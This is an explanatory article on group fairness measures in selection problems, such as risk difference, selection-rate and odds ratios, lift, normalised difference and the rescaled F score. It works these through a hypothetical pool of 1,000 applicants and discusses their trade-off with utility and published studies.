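# Risk difference and other group fairness metrics in selection problems, and their trade-off with utility

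## What is a selection problem, and what counts as utility?

A selection problem involves choosing a limited number of people or items from a larger pool. Examples include shortlisting job candidates, admitting students to a university, choosing images for the first page of search results, and deciding which patients get a clinic's few specialist appointments. In many of these settings, a computer model scores every person or item in the pool, and those with the highest scores are selected.

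Researchers on group fairness study how social groups, such as women and men or people of different ethnic backgrounds, fare in selection problems. They compare the groups using measures such as the share of each group that is selected. Selecting the highest scorers can give groups very different chances, and a decision maker who wants to narrow the gap may have to pass over some of them. The value lost that way, if any, is the cost of fairness. Measuring it requires a definition of value, and the usual one, called utility, rests on more assumptions than its simple form suggests.

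### The formal problem

Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, give the standard form. There are $m$ candidates, and candidate $i$ has a utility $w_i \ge 0$, the value that this candidate would add to the selection. The decision maker chooses $n$ of them, usually a small fraction of the pool, so as to make the total as large as possible. With $x_i = 1$ for a chosen candidate and $x_i = 0$ for everyone else, the problem is

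$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i = n.$$

Sorting the candidates by utility and taking the top $n$ gives the highest total utility, so there is no need to search through the more than $10^{215}$ ways of choosing, for example, 200 people from 1,000. If a selection leaves out someone with utility 0.8 and includes someone with utility 0.6, swapping the two adds 0.2 to the total. Once the $n$ highest are selected, no swap can increase the total. This rule ignores group membership. Mehrotra and Celis call it "Blind" and use it as the baseline for judging fairer methods.

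Bairaktari, Nguyen and Ullman (2021) point out in *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities* that adding up individual values assumes that each score is a good approximation of the candidate's worth, and that this worth does not depend on who else is selected. The second assumption fails for an employer hiring a team of six, because a second accountant adds less than the first. It also fails for a search engine whose ten best images are near-copies of one photograph. The sum is a more reasonable approximation for a large intake of people who will mostly work or study separately.

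The assumption about scores is harder to satisfy because the outcome a decision maker wants usually lies in the future. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a hiring committee whose utility is the sum of the "potentials" of its chosen finalists. They suggest measuring an academic's potential by lifetime citations and an executive's by revenue, but acknowledge that any such measure is imperfect. The committee can only estimate these potentials, and its estimates may be biased against one group.

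Scores also depend on how their components are weighted. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) gives a small example with five candidates, two places and two measures of merit. When both measures have equal weight, the best available pair has a utility of 1.45. A different weighting can bring in another candidate, and the new pair has a utility of 1.425 under the equal weights. That is a loss of 0.025 only if equal weights were the right way to measure merit. Any estimate of the utility lost to fairness therefore depends on the weights used to define utility.

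### A worked pool of 1,000 applicants

Much of the fairness literature treats merit as binary, so a candidate is qualified if they would succeed when selected and unqualified otherwise. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan, 2021) treats qualification as a hidden state. The decision maker sees an applicant's features, and a model turns these into a score for how likely the applicant is to be qualified. The scores are calibrated if, at every score, the share of people who are qualified equals the score, so that 80 of every 100 people with a score of 0.8 are qualified. Each person selected at 0.8 then adds 0.8 of a qualified person on average, so the score can serve as $w_i$, and total utility is the expected number of qualified people selected.

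The groups compared are usually protected groups, which share an attribute such as gender, ethnicity or disability. Their protection comes from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017, *FA*IR*).

Suppose that 1,000 people, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, apply for 200 places, and that the scores are accurate.

| Score band | Chance of success | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Qualified in A | Qualified in B |
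|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 150 | 50 | 120 | 40 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 150 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| Lowest | 0.3 in A, 0.1 in B | 300 | 300 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | | 600 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group's members who are qualified. Here it is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. Half of A's applicants are in the top two bands, compared with a quarter of B's, and A's lowest band also has a higher share of qualified applicants than B's. The counts of qualified people are expected values, treated as actual counts for simplicity. A real employer would rarely know its base rates this well, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

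The 200 applicants in the top band, who score 0.8, exactly fill the places. A threshold of 0.8, meaning a minimum score that everyone must reach, would select the same people. With 250 places, the threshold would fall to 0.6, where 200 people would tie for the last 50 places. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) handles such ties by admitting people exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability, here one in four.

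| | Group A | Group B | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Selected | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Expected qualified among the selected | 120 | 40 | 160 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members in the pool who win a place. This differs from the group's share of the places. Group B holds 25% of the places here, but its selection rate is 12.5%, half that of group A. The risk difference is the gap between the two groups' selection rates, which is 12.5 percentage points here.

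We can judge a result of 160 qualified people out of 200 against three benchmarks. Someone with perfect foresight would fill all 200 places with qualified people, since the pool contains 400 of them. A lottery would find about 80. The third benchmark is a model that gives every person their group's base rate as a score. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show that calibration is not enough, since the model is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between members of the same group. In the worked pool, it would score all of group A at 0.5 and all of group B at 0.25, give every place to group A, and find about 100 qualified people.

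To compare methods across pools of different sizes, Mehrotra and Celis use the utility ratio, which is a method's average utility divided by the average utility of selecting the highest scorers. The top-band selection has a ratio of 1 by definition, and the lottery has a ratio of 80/160, or 0.5. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, use the inverse comparison, the price of fairness, which is the best utility available without a fairness requirement divided by the best available with it. A fair method that selected 144 qualified people from the example pool would have a utility ratio of 0.9 and a price of fairness of about 1.11.

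Utility ratios can make a method look better than it is, because a lottery that ignores the scores already reaches 0.5 in this pool. Taking the highest scorers selects 80 more qualified people than the lottery. A method with a ratio of 0.9 selects 144 qualified people, only 64 more than the lottery, so it loses a fifth of the gain from using the scores. The ratio also doesn't measure how good the scores are. Taking the highest scorers gets a ratio of 1 even when the model is poor, because a poor model lowers the baseline too.

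### Fixed places, open acceptance and ranked lists

Many of the standard fairness measures were developed for classification, where the decision maker judges each person separately and may accept any number. Khalili and colleagues give credit cards as an example. A lender can accept everyone it predicts will repay, because approving one applicant doesn't prevent it from approving another. A selector with a fixed number of places has to reject people it believes are qualified. In the worked example's pool, at least 200 qualified applicants must be rejected, however good the scores are, and the top-band rule rejects 240.

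The threshold also has a different origin in the two settings. With fixed places it falls wherever the places run out. Without them it follows from the payoffs, as Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show. In one of their examples the decision maker gains 1 from accepting someone who succeeds, loses 0.5 from accepting someone who fails, and gets nothing from a rejection. Accepting a person whose chance of success is $p$ is then worth

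$$p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5,$$

which is positive when $p$ exceeds one third. Applied to the worked pool with no limit on places, these payoffs would admit the top two bands, 400 people in all. If the loss from a failure were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the threshold would drop to about 0.29 and the 300 people in group A's lowest band would get in as well, with nobody added from group B. Small changes in payoffs can therefore move an uncapped decision a long way.

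Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, reach the same kind of rule for judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. If the harm of detaining one person equals the benefit of preventing $c$ violent crimes, detention raises utility whenever the defendant's probability of committing a violent crime exceeds $c$. Without a fairness constraint, applying the same threshold to everybody gives the highest utility.

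When the number of places is fixed, the best selection doesn't depend on how different mistakes are weighted. If a rule selects $t$ qualified people from the pool in the worked example, it gives $200 - t$ places to unqualified people and turns away $400 - t$ qualified ones. Each additional qualified person selected reduces both kinds of mistake by one, so a decision maker who worries more about bad hires should choose the same people as one who worries more about missed talent. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that, at a given capacity, minimising any standard measure of error is the same as maximising the number of qualified people selected. This is a good reason to use that number as the utility when places are scarce.

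Order matters in a ranking, but Petersen and colleagues note that when selecting a set, a person's relative position is irrelevant once that person is in. People reading search results give less attention to the lower entries and often stop early. Zehlike and colleagues found in January 2017 that a search for "economist" on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries, returned nine men in the first ten results, while men made up 73% of the first 40. A recruiter who stopped after ten results would therefore have seen a larger share of men than one who read all 40. Because order matters, Zehlike and colleagues distinguish selection utility, which concerns whether the people on the list are better qualified than those left off it, from ordering utility, which concerns whether the better qualified are ranked higher. Only selection utility matters in the worked example.

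Some selections also happen in sequence. In the rolling admissions that Khalili and colleagues study, applicants arrive one at a time, and the decision maker accepts or rejects each one until the places are full. The decision maker can't rank all the applicants before choosing, so they have to set the threshold in advance.

### Whose utility?

In all of these models, utility means the decision maker's utility. The people selected may gain more or less than the decision maker does, or even lose. Detention is the clearest example, because the judge's rule "selects" defendants for something they would rather avoid.

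In lending, the interests of the institution and the applicant can conflict even though people apply to be selected. Liu and colleagues ran simulations on American credit scores from 2003. In one, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even when the borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. They assumed that repayment raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average when the chance of repaying is above about 67%. An applicant with a 75% chance would gain almost 19 points on average from a loan that the bank would lose money on. At 60%, the bank would also lose money, and the borrower would lose 15 points on average. Liu and colleagues assume in general that the institution is more selective than is best for the applicant, because a lender risks the whole sum and earns only the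 interest. This assumption suits lending but need not hold everywhere.

Wilms and Heitz separate the two interests by giving the person affected by the decision their own table of payoffs, which can depend on the outcome as well as the decision. In their example, a medical treatment helps a patient who has the disease but harms one who does not, through its side effects. The selection rate is a special case of this scheme, because it equals a group's average benefit if everyone selected gains 1 and everyone else gains 0, regardless of the outcome. Comparing groups by their selection rates therefore treats a place as equally valuable to everyone who gets one, including the 40 people in the worked pool (30 from group A and 10 from group B) who are selected and then fail.

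## What does risk difference measure, and how does it compare with ratios?

In the worked pool, the top-band selection has selection rates of 25% in group A and 12.5% in group B, so its risk difference is 12.5 percentage points. Demographic parity requires a difference of zero, which means equal selection rates. The sign depends on which group comes first in the subtraction, so many researchers report only the absolute value.

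The gap can also be expressed as a number of places. Selecting 20% of each group would fill the 200 places with 120 people from A and 80 from B. The top-band rule selects 150 from A and 50 from B, so closing the 12.5-point gap in this pool means moving 30 places from A to B.

Calculating the risk difference requires only the decisions and the group labels, so the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) classes it among the measures based on predicted outcomes alone. An employer can calculate it without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed.

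### From epidemiology to hiring

Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, trace the "risk" in the name to biostatistics and epidemiology, where researchers compare how often something happens in two groups. In a selection, the risk is rejection, which is 87.5% for group B and 75% for group A. The difference is 12.5 points, the same as the difference in selection rates, because a rejection rate is 100% minus the selection rate.

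Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, brought such comparisons into data mining, as a way of searching past decisions for signs of discrimination. They based their measures on existing laws and calculated them from a table of counts, which for the worked pool looks like this:

| | Rejected | Selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
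| Group B | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Group A | 450 | 150 | 600 |

Legal systems have used different measures calculated from this table. According to Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Britain's Sex Discrimination Act mentioned the risk difference, the EU Court of Justice put more weight on the ratio of rejection rates, and American courts mainly used the ratio of selection rates. The British case is less clear, though, because Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, reads the same act as using a ratio.

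In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer applied the subtraction to machine learning models and called the result a discrimination score. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) describe Calders and Verwer's census example in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the records had high incomes, which gives a score of 0.19. A simple classifier trained on those records widened the gap to 0.34 in its predictions. Removing gender from the training data reduced the gap only to 0.28, because other features carried much of the same information.

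The measure has since gone by many names. Žliobaitė calls it the mean difference and describes it as the most popular measure in early work on the subject. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which is about software that screens job applicants, both use "statistical parity difference". Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, uses "demographic parity difference", and *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) uses "demographic disparity". With two groups, these all give the same number, apart from the sign. With more than two, they can differ, because Fairlearn by default subtracts the smallest selection rate from the largest, while *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* compares each group with everyone outside it.

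### Ratios from the same table

The selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio or disparate impact ratio, is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. Here it is 12.5/25, or 0.5, so a member of group B is half as likely to win a place as a member of group A. Confusingly, Pedreschi and colleagues also call this ratio the "selection rate". Some researchers always put the same group's rate in the numerator, so their ratio can exceed 1.

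The rejection-rate ratio, which epidemiologists know as the risk ratio or relative risk, is 87.5/75, or about 1.17.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. In group B, 350 people miss out for every 50 who get in, so the odds against selection are 7 to 1. In group A they are 3 to 1. Dividing 7 by 3 gives an odds ratio of about 2.33, which also equals the rejection-rate ratio divided by the selection-rate ratio. Žliobaitė attributes the popularity of odds ratios to logistic regression, a statistical model whose coefficients convert directly into odds ratios. In this pool, a member of B is 1.17 times as likely as a member of A to miss out, and a member of A is twice as likely as a member of B to get in, but readers can easily misread the odds ratio as "2.33 times as likely".

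Lift is a group's selection rate divided by the whole pool's. Group B's selection rate is 12.5% and the pool's is 20%, so B's lift is 0.625, while A's is 1.25. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, extend lift to comparisons within a narrower context, such as people who want a loan for a used car. They also prove that lift equals the group's share of the places divided by its share of the pool. Group B has 25% of the places and 40% of the applicants, and 25/40 is 0.625.

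| Measure | Calculation | Worked pool | Value at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 25% − 12.5% | 12.5 points | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 12.5 / 25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rejection-rate ratio | 87.5 / 75 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Odds ratio (rejection) | (350/50) / (450/150) | 2.33 | 1 |
| Lift of group B | 12.5 / 20 | 0.625 | 1 |

Group B does worse on all five measures. Pedreschi and colleagues note that if a group is at a disadvantage on one such measure, it is at a disadvantage on all of them. The size of the disadvantage can differ greatly from one measure to another.

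### Why the measures disagree about size

In the same 1,000 decisions, one group is half as likely as the other to be selected and 17% more likely to be rejected. The first figure sounds serious and the second fairly mild, but both describe a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The first divides the gap by a selection rate of 25%, and the second divides it by a rejection rate of 75%. When places are scarce, nearly everyone is rejected, so the ratio of rejection rates stays close to 1 even if one group gets almost no places.

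The reverse happens when most people succeed. In a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, Ruggieri and colleagues found that 96.3% of people who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account had a good credit rating. Among women in that group who were not single, the figure was 84.6%, a lift of 0.88, which looks like a modest shortfall. But 15.4% of these women had bad ratings, compared with 3.7% of the whole group, a lift of 4.15. That 15.4% is only two women out of 13. Ruggieri and colleagues responded with a stricter test that calculates the lift for both outcomes and uses the larger.

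The choice of measure affects which cases an investigator with limited time will examine. Pedreschi and colleagues ranked possible cases of discrimination in the same dataset by each measure and compared the top 1,000. Among the measures that compare a protected group with everyone else, the selection-rate ratio and the rejection-rate ratio had the fewest cases in common. The top 1,000 by selection-rate ratio left out a case in which the protected group's rejection rate was almost eight times that of everyone else. The risk difference and the selection-rate ratio had far more cases in common.

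Risk difference and the ratio of selection rates can compare differently across employers whose overall selection rates differ. If one employer selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, and a second selects 6% and 1%, both have a risk difference of 5 percentage points. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.9 for the first employer and about 0.17 for the second.

| Selection rates | Risk difference | Selection-rate ratio | Rejection-rate ratio | Odds ratio |
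|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 5 points | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 6% and 1% | 5 points | 0.17 | 1.05 | 6.32 |

The two employers are equally unfair by risk difference. The second is far worse by selection-rate ratio, since members of one group are six times as likely to be selected as members of the other, but slightly better by rejection-rate ratio. All three calculations are correct, but each measure uses a different standard for when two gaps at different selection rates are the same size.

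In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed photographs of faces to eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked about hiring, legal and healthcare decisions. For each model, they measured the largest gap between groups in the rate of unfavourable answers. Averaged over the three areas, this gap ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 points across the models. They warn that although these gaps look small, one group may receive unfavourable answers several times as often as another where such answers are rare.

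Their results also show that a model that treats every group badly can score well on any comparison of groups, whether a difference or a ratio. Llama-3.2-Vision should have declined questions that a face alone cannot answer, such as whether someone is a nurse or a doctor, but it guessed 99% of the time. Its gap between groups was 0.7 points, the smallest of any model on this test. Rates that are all close to 100% leave little room for a gap.

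### The rescaled version, F

Research on selecting sets often uses a version of the risk difference that runs the other way, with 1 as the fairest value. Mehrotra and Celis define it against a target, which is the share of places that each group ought to receive. If group $g$ has a share $s_g$ of the places and a target share $t_g$, then

$$F = 1 - \min_{g} t_g \times \max_{g,h}\left(\frac{s_g}{t_g} - \frac{s_h}{t_h}\right).$$

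Each fraction shows how far a group is above or below its target, and a fraction of 1 means the group is on target. The formula multiplies the largest difference between any two groups' fractions by the smallest target share, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and then subtracts that result from 1.

Under a proportional target, each group should have the same share of the places as of the pool, which is 60% for A and 40% for B. The top-band selection gives them 75% and 25%:

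$$F = 1 - 0.4 \times \left(\frac{0.75}{0.6} - \frac{0.25}{0.4}\right) = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.625 = 0.75.$$

Under an equal-representation target, each group should have half the places:

$$F = 1 - 0.5 \times \left(\frac{0.75}{0.5} - \frac{0.25}{0.5}\right) = 1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.50.$$

With a proportional target, F has a simple link to the ordinary risk difference. A group's share of the places divided by its share of the pool is its lift, which is also its selection rate divided by the overall selection rate. The gap between two groups' lifts is therefore the gap between their selection rates divided by the overall rate. For two groups this gives

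$$F = 1 - \frac{\text{smaller group's share of the pool} \times \text{risk difference}}{\text{overall selection rate}},$$

where the risk difference is the absolute gap. In the worked pool this is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.125/0.2$, or 0.75 again.

F involves dividing by the overall selection rate, so it behaves more like a ratio than its name suggests. If the two employers above had applicant groups of equal size, F would be about 0.95 for the one selecting 50% and 45% and about 0.29 for the one selecting 6% and 1%, although their risk differences are identical.

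The target matters just as much. Here are four ways of filling the 200 places in the worked pool:

| Places for A and B | Selection rate in A minus B | F, proportional target | F, equal-representation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 0 | 33.3 points | 0.33 | 0 |
| 150 and 50 | 12.5 points | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 120 and 80 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 100 and 100 | −8.3 points | 0.83 | 1 |

A selection with equal rates for both groups scores only 0.80 under the equal-representation target. To reach 1, the selector has to give members of group B a better chance than members of group A. In the top row, the smaller group, B, is shut out completely, which is the worst possible result for that group. F is still 0.33 under the proportional target, because it reaches 0 only when everyone selected comes from the group with the smallest target share.

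Mehrotra and Celis call F the risk difference, and they note that other researchers use that name for 1 − F, up to scaling, which measures unfairness. A risk difference of 0.9 may therefore be close to ideal in one paper and close to the worst case in another, so it helps to check which end of the scale is fair.

### More than two groups

Real applicant pools rarely divide into just two groups. Suppose the pool in the worked example is also half women and half men, and the top-band selection turns out as follows.

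| Subgroup | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in A | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Men in A | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Women in B | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Men in B | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Groups A and B still have selection rates of 25% and 12.5%, while women and men each have a rate of 20%. An audit by gender alone would therefore show no gap, and an audit by group alone would show a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Neither would show that women in B have a selection rate of 5%.

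Romei and Ruggieri use the term intersectional discrimination for disadvantages that arise from a combination of characteristics. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of a lender whose records show no gap between women and men overall, although older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan. They argue that analysts should include such combinations in their list of protected groups.

The most common way to summarize the selection rates of four subgroups in one number is to take the largest gap between any two. This is Fairlearn's default, and Žliobaitė recommends reporting the maximum of all the comparisons, based on conversations with legal experts. In the table, the largest gap is 25 percentage points, between women in A and women in B. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) uses ratios instead, taking the lowest ratio of selection rates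 over all pairs of subgroups, which here is 5/30, or about 0.17.

The largest gap gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which protects minorities that would barely affect an average. However, it depends only on the two extremes. The selection rate of men in B could fall from 20% to 6% without changing the gap, provided the places went to men in A. The gap also tends to grow as an analyst adds subgroups, since a very small group can easily have an extreme rate by chance. The number of combinations rises quickly. Ruggieri and colleagues extracted about 1.45 million rules involving potentially disadvantaged groups from those 1,000 German bank records, even though each rule had to hold for at least ten people.

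Another approach is to compare every group with a fixed reference group. With men in A as the reference, women in B are 15 points behind, men in B are level, and women in A are 10 points ahead. With women in A as the reference, the other three groups are behind by 10, 10 and 25 points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a difference based on the largest gap, but for its ratios it fixes a single pair beforehand, such as the lowest and highest income quarters among loan applicants. Fixing the pair stops an analyst from picking the most striking comparison, and it preserves the direction of the gap. However, the ratio leaves out the middle two income quarters.

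Comparing each group with everyone else avoids choosing a reference group, but "everyone else" is a mixture. Men in B have the same 20% success rate as the rest of the pool only because the rest includes both the most and the least successful subgroups. The choice of comparator has large effects in practice. When Pedreschi and colleagues compared protected groups with the overall average instead of with unprotected people, the list of top 1,000 cases changed almost completely.

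Finally, an analyst can average the absolute gaps, weighting each group by its size. Signed gaps would always average to zero when weighted this way. The four subgroups differ from the overall rate of 20% by 10, 0, 15 and 0 points, so the weighted average is 6 points. This average describes the typical applicant's group reasonably well, but a small group barely affects it. In a pool of 1,000, a subgroup of 20 people that won no places would add only 0.4 points.

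### Should an audit use the difference or the ratio?

Žliobaitė makes the best-known case for differences, based on an experiment with simulated data. Each run gave random scores to 10,000 people and added a known amount of discrimination. At a setting of 50%, for instance, Žliobaitė rearranged the group labels of half the people so that the favoured group held all the top scores in that half, and left the other half random. Žliobaitė then checked how well each measure recovered the setting, averaging over 100 runs. The ratios were very sensitive to the balance between groups and to the share of favourable decisions, and they rose sharply when favourable decisions were rare. They were also asymmetric, since a disadvantage lies between 0 and 1 while an advantage has no upper limit. Žliobaitė advised against ratios altogether and recommended the normalised difference, which divides the risk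 difference by the largest value it could take at the same overall selection rate, or the plain difference when groups and outcomes are well balanced.

Always dividing the lower rate by the higher fixes the lopsidedness. The experiment is harder to assess, because its definition of discrimination largely determines the result. If a fraction $d$ of the people are sorted by group and the rest are ordered randomly, the expected gap is $d$ times the largest possible gap. The normalised difference divides the gap by that maximum, so its expected value is $d$ and it was bound to do well.

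It is debatable whether $d$ is the right measure of discrimination. Suppose the favoured group makes up 10% of the pool, 10% of people get a favourable decision, and the built-in discrimination is 10%. The expected selection rates are then 19% for the favoured group and 9% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.47. On Žliobaitė's scale this discrimination is mild, and the ratio exaggerates it. But an applicant with less than half the chance of a member of the favoured group might well think the ratio is the more accurate measure.

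*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) develops that reply. It accepts that differences are easier to handle mathematically, but argues that they ignore the baseline and so understate disparities where the harm is rare. A difference can also hide a growing relative disparity when rates of harm fall for both groups. If one group's rate falls from 20% to 6% and the other's from 10% to 2%, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, while the ratio rises from 2 to 3. The paper adds that relative risk is the standard measure of disproportionate harm in epidemiology and that regulators often use ratios, as in the American four-fifths rule for selection rates.

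This is a good argument against relying on differences alone when rates are low, as they are in most competitive selections, but it does not establish which ratio to use. The paper uses a ratio of harms, whereas the four-fifths rule compares selection rates. In a competitive selection, the ratio of harms stays close to 1, so an argument for proportional comparison in hiring supports using the selection-rate ratio.

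That ratio is 0 whenever one group's selection rate is 0, whether the other group's rate is 1% or 80%. It also doesn't show how many people are affected, which can be calculated from the difference and the group sizes. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) favors a ratio for comparing groups but adds a separate term for the absolute level of performance. For an audit of a single selection, a simpler remedy is to publish each group's size and selection rate alongside the auditor's preferred summary, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

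## How do the number of places and the size of the pool change the score?

The risk difference depends on where the cut-off falls as well as on the ranking. In the worked pool, selecting the top band fills 200 places and leaves a gap of 12.5 percentage points. With 400 places, the employer would also take the middle band, selecting in total 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 100 of the 400 in group B. The selection rates become 50% and 25%, so the gap doubles to 25 points, even though the applicants' scores are unchanged and members of B are still half as likely as members of A to be selected.

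A larger pool has the opposite effect. If an employer advertises more widely and twice as many people apply for the same 200 places, in the same mix, the selection rates halve to 12.5% and 6.25%, and the risk difference halves to 6.25 points.

Gaps in error rates also change with the cut-off. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that as the cut-off rose, the gap between groups in wrongful acceptances fell towards zero, while the gap in wrongful rejections rose towards 100 percentage points.

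### The largest possible gap

In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) introduced the normalised difference, which divides the gap by its largest possible value, and derived that value. The gap is largest when every member of the favoured group ranks above every member of the protected group.

Suppose there are fewer places than members of the favoured group. They take every place, so their selection rate is the overall selection rate divided by their share of the pool. The protected group's rate is zero, so the gap equals the favoured group's rate. If there are more places than members of the favoured group, they all get in and everyone rejected comes from the protected group. The gap is then the protected group's rejection rate, which is the overall rejection rate divided by that group's share of the pool. The smaller of these two figures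 is always the right one:

$$d_{\max} = \min\left(\frac{\text{overall selection rate}}{\text{favoured group's share}},\ \frac{\text{overall rejection rate}}{\text{protected group's share}}\right).$$

In the worked pool, the normalised difference is 0.375 with either 200 or 400 places. With 200 places, the risk difference is 12.5 points and its maximum is 0.2/0.6, or 33.3 points. With 400 places, both double, to 25 and 66.7 points.

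The agreement ends once the employer reaches the lowest band. Members of A score 0.3 there and members of B score 0.1, so the next 300 places all go to A.

| Places | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Risk difference | Selection-rate ratio | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25 points | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 200 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 0.50 | 0.375 |
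| 400 | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 600 | 83.3% | 25% | 58.3 points | 0.30 | 0.583 |
| 700 | 100% | 25% | 75 points | 0.25 | 1 |
| 900 | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 0.75 | 1 |

With 900 places, the risk difference is the same as with 400, but the normalised difference is at its maximum of 1 because all 100 people rejected belong to group B. It would still be 1 with 990 places if all ten people rejected were from group B, although the risk difference would be only 2.5 points. The normalised difference measures how close the selection comes to putting one group entirely ahead of the other, not how much the protected group loses.

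When places are scarce, the normalised difference is also closely tied to the selection-rate ratio. If $\alpha$ is the favoured group's share of the pool and $q$ is the ratio, then as long as there are no more places than members of the favoured group,

$$\text{normalised difference} = \frac{\alpha(1-q)}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)q}.$$

The normalised difference here does not depend on the number of places, so the first three rows agree. Žliobaitė advises against using ratios, yet in most competitive selections the recommended measure is a ratio adjusted for group size. The adjustment is large. If members of the favoured group are twice as likely to get in, the normalised difference is 0.47 when they make up 90% of the pool and 0.09 when they make up 10%.

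### A test on census data

Žliobaitė tried the measure on the Adult dataset, American census records that researchers often use to test predictions of who has a high income. Žliobaitė trained a logistic regression on half the records without gender as an input, scored the other half, and moved the acceptance threshold from 0 to 1. The raw gap between men and women disappeared at both ends, where the model accepts everyone or no one. The normalised difference stayed roughly level over much of the range, close to its value in the data.

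A second experiment compared logistic regression, naive Bayes (which treats each feature as separate evidence) and a decision tree. Žliobaitė trained each model with gender, without gender, and without gender on "massaged" data. Massaging uses a model to rank everyone, then relabels the lowest-ranked men with high incomes as low-income and an equal number of the highest-ranked women with low incomes as high-income, until the gap in the training data is zero. Žliobaitė left the test data unchanged. In the table, the normalised difference has a maximum of 100 instead of 1.

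| Model and treatment | Predicted high income | Accuracy | Risk difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 24.7% | | 19.9 | 54.4 |
| Logistic regression, with gender | 20.2% | 84.9% | 18.3 | 61.4 |
| Logistic regression, without gender | 20.1% | 84.9% | 17.6 | 59.6 |
| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1% | 83.5% | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Naive Bayes, with gender | 15.4% | 81.9% | 13.5 | 59.7 |
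| Naive Bayes, without gender | 14.4% | 81.4% | 10.9 | 51.3 |
| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4% | 81.5% | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Decision tree, with gender | 19.6% | 85.1% | 17.9 | 61.9 |
| Decision tree, without gender | 19.6% | 85.0% | 17.9 | 61.8 |
| Decision tree, massaged | 22.9% | 83.5% | 6.1 | 18.1 |

Naive Bayes without gender has a raw gap of 10.9 points, compared with 19.9 in the data, but most of this apparent improvement came from accepting fewer people. The model predicted a high income for only 14.4% of people instead of 24.7%, which lowers the largest possible gap. The normalised difference fell only from 54.4 to 51.3. All nine models have a smaller raw gap than the data, but five have a larger normalised one.

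Massaging reduced the gap on both measures, but the raw gap still doesn't show how much the classifiers differ after normalisation. Logistic regression and naive Bayes have almost the same raw gap after massaging (6.9 and 6.8 points), while their normalised differences are 21.3 and 29.7.

Accuracy has the same problem. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, so Žliobaitė recommends adjusting accuracy too, with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model beats random guessing at the same acceptance rate. Neither adjustment is needed when the methods being compared all accept the same share of people, so the raw gap is enough to compare methods that fill the same 200 places from the same pool.

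Žliobaitė tested six measures in simulations for the 2015 survey: the plain and normalised differences, the selection-rate ratio, the odds ratio, lift and mutual information. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group helps predict their outcome, understated moderate discrimination and couldn't show which group was favoured. Lift was steadier than the other two ratios, but could still exaggerate discrimination when 10% or 90% of decisions were favourable.

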